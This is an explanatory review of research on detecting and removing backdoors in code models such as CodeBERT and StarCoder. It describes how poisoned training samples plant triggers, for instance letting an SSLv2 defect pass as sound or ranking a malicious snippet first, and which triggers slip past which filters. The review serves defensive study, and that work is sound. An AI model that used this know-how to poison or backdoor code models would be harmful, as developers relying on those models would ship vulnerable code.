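# Detecting and removing backdoors in code models: defenses from Chinese software-engineering groups

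## How backdoors enter code models and how defenses are judged

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to classify, search, repair, summarize or write it. A backdoor in such a model is a learned link between a pattern in the input, called the trigger, and an output chosen by an attacker. The model gives that output when code contains the trigger but otherwise works normally, and its scores on standard tests barely change. Researchers in image recognition and language processing studied backdoors before software engineers did. Groups in China have since published many of the defenses designed for code.

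The trigger can be a single harmless line. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a function that opens a connection with SSLv2, an obsolete and insecure encryption protocol. Clean and backdoored defect detectors both label the function defective. When the attacker adds a line that declares an unused variable, the backdoored detector labels the function sound, although the fault is still there. Anyone who knows the trigger can therefore get faulty code past the check and into a project.

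To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to influence the model's training. This distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at the time of use to exploit a weakness the model already has.

### Tasks, datasets and models

Most of the experiments concern four tasks, including defect detection, clone detection and code repair. A defect detection model labels a function as defective or not. A clone detection model predicts whether two pieces of code are the same or similar. This helps to find plagiarism, and a backdoor lets copied code pass as original. A code repair model takes a buggy function and writes a corrected one. In another example from Li and colleagues, a clean repair model replaces SSLv2 with a safe setting, while the backdoored model replaces it with SSLv3, which is also vulnerable and looks almost identical to the right answer.

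Code search ranks snippets by how well they match a plain-language request. The attacker wants a bad snippet near the top. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues show a snippet with a reported denial-of-service weakness moving from thirteenth place to first for a query about checking web addresses.

Four public datasets recur from study to study. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, used all of them, with these sizes and targets:

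| Task | Dataset | Language | Training examples | Test examples | Output the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Devign | C | 21,854 | 2,732 | "Not defective" |
| Clone detection | BigCloneBench | Java | 90,102 | 41,514 | "Not a clone" |
| Code search | CodeSearchNet | Python | 251,820 | 14,918 | High rank for queries containing "file" |
| Code repair | Bugs2Fix | Java | 46,680 | 5,835 | A fixed malicious function |

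Devign comes from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. CodeSearchNet pairs functions with their comments, and the comments stand in for search queries. Bugs2Fix pairs buggy Java functions with their fixed versions.

Studies usually attack CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, which predate large code models. Their makers trained them on large, general collections of code, and experimenters then fine-tune them by training them further on data for one task. The poison is usually in this fine-tuning data. Several studies use a larger model, StarCoder, which comes from the open-source BigCode project and covers more than 80 programming languages. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the version with one billion parameters, which just meets the usual minimum size for a code LLM.

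### Planted samples and released models

A defender's options depend on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. In *Security of Language Models for Code*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 16 papers on backdoor attacks against code models. Thirteen describe attacks that poison training data and four describe attacks that tamper with the model itself (one paper covers both).

In data poisoning, the attacker can only plant training samples. People who train code models collect code from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, or download public benchmarks, and an attacker can publish in the same places. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls less than 3% of the training data, does not know the model's architecture and does not take part in the training. The defender has a suspect dataset and has not yet trained on it. They know that poisoning is possible, but not what the trigger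 looks like or how many samples contain it.

Sun and colleagues also assume the defender has a small set of clean code in the same language, taken from a trusted public dataset or written by a generative model. They took theirs from CodeXGLUE, a standard collection of code benchmarks. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory test. But Li and colleagues list poisoned copies of public benchmarks as one possible route of attack, so in practice the defender's set could contain poisoned code if its source is compromised.

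In the other threat model, the defender downloads a finished model from a site such as Hugging Face, or pays an outside firm to train one, and the model already contains a backdoor. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this defender has full access to the model and a few clean samples, but doesn't know the trigger or the output it produces. The experiments used 30 samples per class to search for the trigger, and then a tenth of the original training set to repair the model, which is more data than "a few" samples suggests.

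Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted only one backdoor and left most possible outputs unaffected, because more backdoors would raise the risk of discovery. This is plausible, but an attacker who controls training could behave differently. They made their test models without using that control, by poisoning training data and fine-tuning in the ordinary way, so the experiments test a defense for released models against attacks that a data poisoner could have carried out.

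### The attacks used as tests

Defense studies reuse a small set of attacks. BNC, by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, uses dead-code triggers, which are statements that never run or that run without affecting the result. One version puts the same statement in every poisoned sample, and another varies it. BadCode and CodePoisoner use identifier triggers, which are placed in function or variable names. CodePoisoner is a family of attacks that also includes a dead-code variant, but later defense studies mostly use the renaming one. AFRAIDOOR also uses identifier triggers but optimizes them for each sample, so a defender cannot rely on finding the same suspicious name in every poisoned sample.

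These attacks work very well on undefended models. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.3% for CodePoisoner with 2% of the training data poisoned. With only 1% poisoned, Sun and colleagues measured an average success rate of 99.24% on defect detection across BNC, BadCode and CodePoisoner. CodeBERT's accuracy on clean code fell from 63.5% to 61.9%, a drop too small to reveal the backdoor.

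Some kinds of trigger are much easier to see than others. In the code-search study, Sun and colleagues asked a small panel of six computer science undergraduates to pick out the triggered snippets in sets of 100, of which 25 carried a trigger. The students had seen examples of backdoors in images or ordinary text, but not in code. Their F1 scores were between 0.87 and 0.98 against an older attack with dead-code triggers, and between 0.35 and 0.46 against BadCode. F1 combines the share of triggered snippets they found with the share of their picks that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

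Sun and colleagues tested their released-model defense only on identifier triggers because, they say, people and static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, can easily catch dead-code triggers. Their results therefore do not show how well the method would work against dead-code triggers that those checks missed.

Weak test conditions are a common problem in backdoor research. *SoK* (2025), a review of how backdoor defenses are evaluated across machine learning, found that over 73% of defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. Most had faced only attacks that attach false labels to the poisoned samples. Research on code models uses more realistic data, since Devign and the other three datasets consist largely of code from real projects. But in its defect and clone detection tests, poisoned samples also typically pair the trigger with a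 wrong label, and an attacker who left the labels correct might be harder to catch.

### Where a defense can act

A defender can step in at four points: before training, during training, on the finished model, and on each input.

Some defenses look for poisoned samples and delete them before training. CodeDetector looks for them using a model trained on the suspect data, and KillBadCode checks how predictable the code is. Researchers call these "pre-training defenses", which is confusing because "pre-training" usually means the first, general round of training. These defenses don't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

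During training, the defender can change the training procedure so that the model does not learn the trigger, even if the data is poisoned. DeCE does this by replacing the usual loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

Once a model has been trained, the defender tries to remove the backdoor. EliBadCode reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, which permanently removes the backdoor if it works.

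The last chance to stop an attack comes when someone submits code to the model. *CodePurify* (2024) describes a system that checks each piece of submitted code for a trigger and cleans the code before the model answers. The backdoor stays in the model, so the check has to run every time. Sun and colleagues add that this type of defense cannot show whether a model has a backdoor until a triggered input arrives.

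All this work is recent. Chen and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2024 and found four papers on backdoor defenses for code models and 16 on attacks. Two of the four defenses worked before training, one during training and one afterwards.

The largest body of work comes from the State Key Laboratory for Novel Software Technology at Nanjing University, where Yuchen Chen, Chunrong Fang, Zhenyu Chen and Baowen Xu are regular authors. Weisong Sun, who began there, moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the two universities now publish together, including the papers on KillBadCode and EliBadCode. At Peking University, Jia Li, Ge Li, Zhi Jin and others built CodeDetector with co-authors at Zhejiang University and Huawei. The Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has also contributed. The same people often develop both attacks and defenses.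 The Nanjing group wrote BadCode, an attack, with Purdue University, and the CodeDetector paper also introduced the CodePoisoner attack. The defenses are therefore tested against attacks designed by people who understand them, but a handful of teams chose both the attacks and how the defenses are tested.

### How the studies keep score

The two basic measures for a method that filters training data are recall, the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 samples contains 100 poisoned ones. A filter that flags 95 of the poisoned samples and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Even at these rates, about five in six of the 590 samples it would delete are clean, because the dataset has far more clean samples than poisoned ones. The filter also misses five poisoned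 samples, and finding out whether those are enough to plant a backdoor requires training a model on the filtered data and attacking it.

Defenders try to lower the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of inputs that get the attacker's output once the trigger is inserted. Experimenters measure it on inputs that do not belong to the attacker's target class. For example, if a detector passes 99 of 100 faulty functions once they carry the trigger, the ASR is 99%.

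Code search models rank snippets instead of assigning classes, so researchers measure attacks by the average normalized rank (ANR): the average position of the triggered snippet, as a percentage of the list. If three queries each return 100 snippets, and the triggered one comes 8th, 10th and 15th, the ANR is 11%. Defenders want a high ANR. Experimenters usually start with snippets about halfway down the list, so a clean model scores somewhat under 50%. In the BadCode experiments, Sun and colleagues measured an average ANR of 47.36% on clean models and 11.13% on backdoored ones. In a long list, a snippet ranked at 11% is still far from the first page. But when the researchers started from snippets in 11th place, just below the ten results that users typically see, the attack pushed 78.75% of them into the top ten.

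Studies also report the defended model's accuracy, or a similar measure, on its normal task, because a defect detector that labeled all code defective would have an ASR of zero but be useless.

ASR does not fall to zero when the backdoor is gone, which affects how to read almost every result on defect detection. A clean model also makes mistakes, and some of them match what the attacker wanted. Suppose a clean detector catches 69 of 100 faulty functions and passes the other 31. If those functions contain a trigger that the detector has not been trained to respond to, it will still pass about 31 of them, so its ASR is about 31% even though it has no backdoor.

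Sun and colleagues found that clean CodeBERT had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 30.82% on defect detection, where its accuracy was only 63.5%, but 1.61% on clone detection, where it makes almost no errors. They attribute the difference to the model's ordinary errors. On defect detection, the rate also varied with the trigger, from 21.35% for varied dead code to 46.29% for CodePoisoner's renaming, presumably because even a meaningless edit can change a low-confidence prediction. Clean StarCoder-1B averaged 57.79% on the same task. A defense that lowers a backdoored StarCoder-1B's ASR to 58% there has therefore done about as much as one could expect, even though the figure looks high.

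The floor also depends on the counting rule. Li and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. In the example above, those are the 69 functions the detector caught. If none of them flips, the ASR is 0%, which is what all of their clean models score. An ASR of 5% in one paper and 33% in another may therefore describe equally successful defenses. Where a study counts every faulty function, an ASR far below the clean model's needs explaining, because restoring the clean model alone would not produce it.

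## Finding poisoned samples with a model trained on them

A defender who suspects that a dataset is poisoned can train a model on all of it, letting the model learn any backdoor, and then use that model to find samples that stand out. They delete those samples and train a new model on the rest. Most of the time goes into training the first model, which the defender then discards. When Sun and colleagues tested two filters of this kind, training the first model took 33 of 37 minutes on the defect detection data and more than 24 of 25 hours on the code repair data.

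### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Both filters come from image recognition. They work on representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input before it produces an answer.

Activation clustering assumes that a model gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. For example, it may label a sound function "not defective" because of its code and a poisoned one because of the trigger. The defender takes all the training samples with one label, records the activations they produce in the model's last hidden layer, and usually reduces these to fewer dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits the samples into two clusters. Since an attacker normally poisons only a small share of the data, the defender deletes a cluster if it is smaller than a set size.

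K-means finds two clusters whether or not the data contains poison, so the method can flag clean data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested it on a dataset with no poisoned samples. With the code generation model CodeT5+, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the data. Another version, which compressed and clustered the model's activity differently, flagged 1%.

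Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, give each sample a score instead. The defender again takes the samples with one label. Let R(xⱼ) be the representation of sample xⱼ, and μ the average of all the representations. Subtracting μ from each one and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction in which the samples are most spread out. The score of a sample is

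τⱼ = ((R(xⱼ) − μ) · v)²

If the trigger shifts all the poisoned samples the same way, they increase the data's spread in that direction and get high scores. The defender guesses the largest number of poisoned samples the data could contain and deletes 1.5 times as many, starting from the highest score. If the guess is 100 and exactly right, the method deletes 150 samples, and at least 50 of them are clean.

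Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who created the BNC attack, adapted this method to code. Code varies in so many ways that the trace of a trigger may not lie along a single direction, so they scored samples on the top k directions. This worked better with k = 10 than with k = 1. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) reports that the method detected both fixed and grammar-generated triggers at a high rate in simple code models. Those tests used code2vec and code2seq, which are older than CodeBERT.

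On CodeBERT, both methods did badly. Sun and colleagues used them as baselines for KillBadCode, their own filter, and poisoned 1% of the training data in each test. These are the averages over five attacks:

| Task | Clustering: recall | Clustering: FPR | Spectral signatures: recall | Spectral signatures: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 27.2% | 26.2% | 26.1% | 13.2% |
| Clone detection | 22.8% | 34.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
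| Code search | 16.8% | 26.8% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Code repair | 55.0% | 31.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

A filter that deleted samples at random would have a recall equal to its false positive rate. Clustering was barely better than random deletion on defect detection and worse on clone detection and code search. Spectral signatures were better than random only on defect detection, where they still missed about three quarters of the poisoned samples.

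Clustering's average on code repair combines two high detection rates with three low ones. The method found 98.6% of the samples poisoned with BadCode's fixed trigger and 99.8% of those poisoned with BNC's varied dead code, but only 14% to 33% of those from the other three attacks. It probably split the data into two clusters by the trigger in the first two cases and by some other feature of the code in the rest. Even in the two successful cases, it also deleted about 30% of the clean data, or some 14,000 functions.

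The same study's precision figures (the share of flagged samples that are actually poisoned) are inconsistent with a poisoning rate of 1%. For clustering against BadCode's fixed trigger on defect detection, it reports 30.71% recall, a 9.06% FPR and 77.14% precision. At a 1% poisoning rate, that recall and FPR would give a precision of about 3%.

Improta also tested the two methods on an attack that has no trigger, and so is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The attacker replaces secure training examples with vulnerable code that does the same job. The results show how much the methods depend on a trigger. With 20% of the data poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage, the best F1 score was 0.40 for clustering and 0.34 for spectral signatures. Semgrep, which searches code for known unsafe patterns and needs no trained model, scored 0.70, but only 0.40 when 5% of the data was poisoned.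 The training set had only about 1,200 samples.

### Better settings for spectral signatures

Some of these failures may come from poor settings. Many studies of code models copy their settings from earlier work, using k = 10 and deleting a share of the samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other settings work better for code summarization, in which a model describes a function in plain language. The attacker wanted the model to produce a fixed sentence saying that the function loads safely.

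They used three attacks: identical dead code in every poisoned sample, varied dead code, and AFRAIDOOR. Each attack poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, which made nine cases. In each case they tried every combination of seven values of k between 1 and 50, representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and deletion of 10% or 15% of the data. The 252 combinations took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors, largely because the researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) by retraining a model on the remaining data.

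At 1% poisoning, the usual settings already reduced the ASR to 0% for all three attacks. At higher rates, the choice of settings often mattered a great deal:

| Trigger | 5% poisoned: usual settings | 5% poisoned: best settings | 10% poisoned: usual settings | 10% poisoned: best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical dead code | 98.3% | 28.1% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied dead code | 100% | 4.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
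| AFRAIDOOR | 0% | 0% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The best settings gave a lower ASR than the usual settings in five of the nine cases. Le and colleagues count six cases where the usual settings were not optimal, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. The sixth appears to be a case where both settings gave an ASR of 0%. Without it, the average improvement is 50 points.

These figures are the best results tuning could achieve within the range tested. The researchers picked the best settings after measuring the ASR with triggers they had planted themselves, which a real defender cannot do.

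The best value of k seems to depend on how much of the data is poisoned. At 1% poisoning, settings with k of 10 or more left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% when k was 3 or less. Le and colleagues recommend a small k for higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. Small values did better by 6.4 points at 5% poisoning and 1.5 points at 10%, both well within the margins of error.

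To choose k this way, the defender needs a rough estimate of the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the model's test score with published results, because if the test data is poisoned too, the model can score unusually well by repeating the attacker's sentence. In their experiment, poisoning 10% of the data raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, from 17.69 to about 26. At 1%, the score stayed between 17.4 and 19.5, so a normal score doesn't rule out light poisoning.

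The study also shows that a few remaining poisoned samples can keep a backdoor working. With 5% of the data poisoned by identical dead code, the best settings left a dataset that was 99.83% clean, which implies a recall of about 97%. The retrained model still had an ASR of 28%. Sun and colleagues had found only 7% of the samples with this kind of trigger in the same Python dataset, but their task was code search, they poisoned 1% of the data, and their filter deleted a smaller share of the dataset. Because the two recall figures differ so much, neither can be taken as typical of the method.

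Retraining a model for every setting is slow, so researchers often use recall as a substitute for attack success rate (ASR). Recall can mislead when poisoning rates differ. In a dataset of 10,000 samples, a filter with 90% recall leaves 10 poisoned samples if 100 were poisoned, but it leaves 100 if 1,000 were poisoned, which may be enough for a backdoor.

Le and colleagues instead propose negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the remaining samples that are clean. They ranked the settings by each measure and compared those rankings with a ranking by how much each setting reduced the ASR, using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Overall, the correlation was 0.761 for NPV and 0.311 for recall.

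Part of this advantage is hard to explain. At both 5% and 10% poisoning, the study reports a correlation of about 0.57 for NPV and about zero for recall. Yet at a fixed poisoning rate, NPV depends only on recall and on how much data the filter deletes, which was always 10% or 15%, so the two measures should rank the settings almost identically.

NPV is also of little direct use to a defender, who would have to know which samples are poisoned to calculate it. It can help researchers who plant the poison themselves, but it did not always separate good settings from bad ones in a small follow-up test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model. With 1% of the data poisoned by varied dead code, raising k from 10 to 50 cut the ASR from 100% to 50%, while NPV stayed at 99.9568%. The same change cut AFRAIDOOR's ASR from 25% to 12.5% but left the ASR for identical dead code at 100%. All these ASRs are multiples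 of 12.5%, which suggests that the test used very few triggered inputs.

The filter may also miss some poisoned functions because differences in code length and complexity hide the trace of the trigger. With CodeBERT's representations and 5% of the data poisoned by AFRAIDOOR, the poisoned functions that the filter missed averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those it caught. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59 for those caught.

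### CodeDetector

The Peking University group designed CodeDetector for code, and it looks for the trigger itself. Li and colleagues reasoned that a trigger must strongly influence the model's answers and make them wrong. CodeDetector tests for these two properties in turn.

The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and then applies integrated gradients, a general method for explaining a network's predictions. To score each token, the method moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to that token. CodeDetector rescales the scores within each sample and keeps every token that scores above 0.5. Many of these tokens are harmless, since ordinary code also influences the output.

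The second step separates the triggers from the harmless tokens. CodeDetector inserts each candidate into every sample of a test set and measures the model's performance again. If performance was p before and pᵢ after, the token counts as a trigger when

(p − pᵢ) / p ≥ 0.3

CodeDetector then deletes every training sample that contains the token. If no candidate reaches the threshold, it classifies the dataset as clean, whereas the spectral signatures method always deletes some samples.

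In the original experiment, published in 2022, Li and colleagues made five datasets in which 2% of the samples were poisoned. One attack, BadNet, inserted a meaningless token that often broke the code. The other four attacks came from their own CodePoisoner.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless token (BadNet) | 99.5% | 100% |
| Renamed identifier | 89.4% | 100% |
| Constant replaced by an expression | 86.6% | 100% |
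| Dead code | 73.5% | 100% |
| Code written by a language model | 37.7% | 40.8% |

The first four results are strong, and the lower precision does little harm. In a dataset of 10,000 samples with 200 poisoned, a precision of 73.5% means losing about 72 clean samples, a false positive rate below 1%. ONION, a defense for ordinary text that the researchers adapted as a baseline, never exceeded 2.8% precision.

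The last attack was much harder to detect because the language model wrote a different snippet for each poisoned sample. CodeDetector found only the samples containing words that the language model used often. The samples it missed would still make up about 1.2% of the filtered data, probably enough to plant a backdoor.

The threshold of 0.3 may not suit every task. Suppose a defect detector has an accuracy of 62% on a test set in which half the functions are sound. A perfect trigger makes the model label everything "not defective", which lowers its accuracy to 50%. This is a relative drop of only 19%, so CodeDetector would miss the trigger. On clone detection, a perfect trigger makes the model always output "not a clone", and its F1 score falls to zero. Li and colleagues chose 0.3 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.5. Sun and colleagues later tried adjusting the threshold for each dataset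 but still got poor results against complex triggers.

### The dispute over multi-token triggers

Sun and colleagues argue that CodeDetector fails when a trigger consists of several tokens, because it tests tokens one at a time. To show this, they trained a clone detector on data poisoned with a dead-code statement from BNC. The statement compared the result of a mathematical function with a number it could never equal. Inserting the whole statement into clean code reduced the model's F1 score to almost zero. When they inserted each token separately, the largest drop was 0.01, far below CodeDetector's threshold.

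But CodeDetector found every dead-code sample in its original test, and those triggers also had several tokens. Li and colleagues explain that the model had split an invented variable name into two unusual parts. CodeDetector identified each part as a trigger and deleted every sample that contained both, without reconstructing the whole statement. BNC's statement contained only common programming words and numbers, none of which had much effect alone. The two results are compatible because CodeDetector can detect a long trigger if some part of it is distinctive enough to activate the backdoor.

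A direct comparison would show how often this matters, but the KillBadCode paper does not include one. Sun and colleagues rebuilt CodeDetector from its published description, got poor results and emailed its developers for help. They had no reply by the time they wrote the paper, so they put the results in an online repository instead. In the abstract, they say that KillBadCode significantly outperformed four baselines, one of which is CodeDetector, but the main results table covers only the other three.

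Sun and colleagues write that CodeDetector is not open source, but the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues describes it as open source and links to a repository. Both statements could be true if the repository was incomplete or no longer available. If the rebuilt version differs from the original, its poor results may be weak evidence about CodeDetector. The clone detection test would then be the better evidence against it, though that test covered only one trigger on one dataset.

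## Finding poisoned samples by how predictable the code is

Another kind of filter takes less compute because it examines only the code and needs no model trained on the suspect data. Programmers write in repetitive ways, so a line or name inserted by an attacker may look out of place. Software engineers call the predictability of code its naturalness.

### Measuring predictability

In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) measured how predictable ordinary code is. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the n − 1 tokens before it by counting how often sequences appear in the training code. For example, if `for`, `(` and `i` appear in that order 100 times and `=` comes next 90 times, a 4-gram model gives `=` a probability of 90%.

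Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a whole piece of code. For a snippet of N tokens, a₁ to a_N, the cross-entropy of a 4-gram model is

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₃, aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit of surprise to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. Perplexity, which some studies use instead, is 2 to the power of H, so the two rise and fall together.

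Hindle and colleagues compared ten Java projects with two large collections of English. For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as n rose from 1 to 10. For Java, it was much lower, under 2 bits in some cases, and leveled off around n = 3 or 4. Much of the gap comes from brackets, semicolons and other fixed syntax.

A plain count gives zero probability to any sequence absent from the training data, which would make its surprise infinite. Practical models use smoothing to give unseen sequences a small probability, but these sequences still add a lot of surprise. A trigger that never occurs in clean code should therefore stand out, but so should harmless code from an unfamiliar source. Hindle and colleagues found that a model trained on one Java project always predicted other projects less well than a model trained on those projects' own code.

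### ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), most of them at Tsinghua University, used the same idea to find triggers in English text. Their method, *ONION*, deletes each word of a sentence in turn and measures the perplexity of the rest with GPT-2, a general language model. If the perplexity was p₀ for the full sentence and pᵢ without word i, the suspicion score of that word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means the sentence reads better without the word. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", for example, the meaningless trigger "cf" gets a high score. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the possibly backdoored model. In tests on three text classification datasets, removing these words lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy by about one point.

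ONION also removes harmless words. In one test, it removed at least one word from 28.8% of clean movie-review sentences. The classifier usually still identified the sentiment correctly, so these mistakes did little harm. They would do far more harm in a training-data filter that deleted a whole sample whenever it flagged one word.

Sun and colleagues turned ONION into such a filter as a baseline for KillBadCode. They replaced GPT-2 with CodeLlama, a code LLM with seven billion parameters. The average false positive rate was 63% on clone detection, 69% on defect detection, 74% on code repair and 80% on code search. Average recall was 25% to 43%, so the filter flagged a larger share of clean samples than of poisoned ones. This is odd, because adding a trigger to a function should not make it look less suspicious. One possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues counted a poisoned sample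 as found only if ONION picked out the trigger itself.

The comparison may also have been unfair to ONION. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so any token whose deletion lowered perplexity counted as suspicious. They describe this as the original setting, but Qi and colleagues used a threshold above zero and tuned it on separate data.

A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but would not have helped with long triggers. In one poisoned C function, deleting the ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` made the code more predictable. Deleting any single token of the dead-code trigger made it less predictable, presumably because an incomplete statement is even stranger than the complete one.

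### KillBadCode

Before building their own filter, Sun and colleagues checked whether triggers make code less predictable. They trained a 4-gram model on clean C functions and inserted either an identifier trigger or a dead-code trigger. Both raised perplexity, and dead code raised it more. But the scores of clean and poisoned functions overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

They also checked whether dead code written by programmers would look suspicious. This code lowered perplexity by 0.267 in 20 clean functions, while the inserted dead code raised perplexity by 0.150 in 20 poisoned functions. This makes sense because a programmer's own dead code usually fits its surroundings, but the sample is very small.

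KillBadCode therefore looks for tokens that make code less predictable across the whole dataset, rather than judging functions one at a time. The defender first trains a 4-gram model on about 2,000 clean snippets, which need no labels. The defender then splits each snippet in the suspect dataset into tokens and uses the model to calculate the snippet's cross-entropy, H. Each token is deleted in turn, and the cross-entropy of the remaining code, Hᵢ, is calculated. If Hᵢ is lower than H, the drop counts against the deleted token; increases are ignored. Cross-entropy is averaged per token, so shortening a snippet does not automatically lower it.

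The defender then adds up the drops for each distinct token t:

D(t) = Σ max(0, H − Hᵢ), over every occurrence of t in the dataset

KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and the defender deletes every sample that contains any of them. If the defender removed only the trigger, a faulty function would keep the attacker's label, "not defective", and would still mislead the new model.

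If deleting a trigger lowers cross-entropy by 0.05 in each of 200 functions, the total drop is 10. Deleting an unusual variable name might lower cross-entropy by more each time, say 0.2, but if the name occurs only five times, the total drop is 1. Sun and colleagues saw the same reversal with a real trigger and the harmless token `hex`.

Adding up the drops also helps with long triggers. One distinctive token from a dead-code statement is enough for KillBadCode to delete every poisoned sample, so it does not have to reconstruct the whole statement. But it always chooses ten tokens. If the trigger is a single token, the other nine are harmless, and KillBadCode also deletes the clean samples that contain them. For the same reason, it will delete part of a dataset that contains no poison.

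### Detection and retraining results

Sun and colleagues tested five triggers on four tasks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in all 20 cases. The FPR varied widely:

| Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode, one fixed token | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| BadCode, one of five tokens | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
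| BNC, identical dead code | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| BNC, varied dead code | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
| CodePoisoner, renaming | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |

Sun and colleagues give the average FPR as 8.30%, but these 20 figures average 6.81%. They also say the highest rate was 10.07%, but that is the average for defect detection.

Renaming produced the most false positives on every task. KillBadCode deletes a clean sample only if it contains one of the ten chosen tokens, so in the worst case nearly a quarter of the clean functions must have contained at least one of them.

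The researchers then trained CodeBERT on the filtered data and attacked it. These are the averages over the five triggers:

| Task | Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model | After KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | ASR | 30.82% | 99.24% | 33.53% |
| Clone detection | ASR | 1.61% | 100% | 4.00% |
| Code repair | ASR | 0% | 100% | 3.82% |
| Code search | ANR | 47.22% | 5.03% | 55.34% |

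On defect detection, the ASR came within three points of the clean model's. The filter worked about as well for StarCoder-1B. Performance on the normal tasks hardly changed. Even after the filter deleted almost a quarter of the clean functions in the renaming case, CodeBERT's accuracy was 61.96%, compared with 63.50% for a model trained on all the clean data.

The code repair result is harder to explain, because the ASR was still 15.18% for the version of BadCode that chooses among five tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write one particular malicious function. If KillBadCode had removed every poisoned sample, the new model would never have seen that function and should almost never write it. Either some poisoned samples survived, in which case recall was below 100%, or the ASR was measured incorrectly.

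### How much of the deleted data is clean

Poisoning 1% of the 21,854 training samples for defect detection makes about 219 poisoned and 21,635 clean ones. Against BadCode's fixed token, KillBadCode had 100% recall and an FPR of 3.81%. It would therefore delete all 219 poisoned samples and about 824 clean ones:

precision = 219 / (219 + 824) ≈ 21%

About four in five of the deleted samples are clean. In the renaming case, the filter would delete about 5,070 clean samples, and precision would be only 4%.

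The study reports a precision of 96.42% for BadCode's fixed token. With the same recall and FPR, precision can be that high only if the data contains about one clean sample for every poisoned one. Most of KillBadCode's other precision figures imply the same ratio, as does clustering's precision against the same trigger. Sun and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated precision on balanced sets, but they do not say so, and ONION's figures for defect detection imply three to five clean samples per poisoned one. This makes the reported precision and F1 scores a poor basis for comparing the methods, and they greatly understate how much clean data a defender would lose at 1% poisoning.

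Losing the data may not matter much in a large public dataset, since accuracy fell so little. It would matter more to a company with a small collection of its own code, or to anyone who wanted to inspect the flagged samples by hand.

Sun and colleagues suggest recovering some of the clean samples by training a model on the filtered data, using it to label the deleted samples, and restoring those whose predicted label matches the original. They report that this lowered the FPR but do not give the effect on recall. The loss of recall could be serious on defect detection, where the poisoned samples are faulty functions labeled "not defective". A model trained on the filtered data gives that label to about a third of faulty functions that contain a trigger, so it could restore around 70 of the 219 poisoned samples.

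### Why a simple model works better

A code LLM predicts code far better than a 4-gram model, so it might seem the better tool for finding strange tokens. In this test it was much worse. Sun and colleagues tried three models on the defect detection data poisoned with BadCode:

| Language model | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model | 100% | 3.81% |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% |

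CodeLlama flagged every poisoned sample, but it also flagged 93% of the clean data, so its perfect recall is little evidence that it can tell the two apart. The ten tokens it selected must have been so common that nearly every clean function contained at least one.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much context each model uses. A 4-gram model uses only the three previous tokens and is trained on only a few thousand snippets. If the trigger wasn't in its training data, it predicts both the trigger and the tokens just after it badly. CodeBERT and CodeLlama can use the rest of the function to interpret an odd token, so deleting the token changes their overall score very little.

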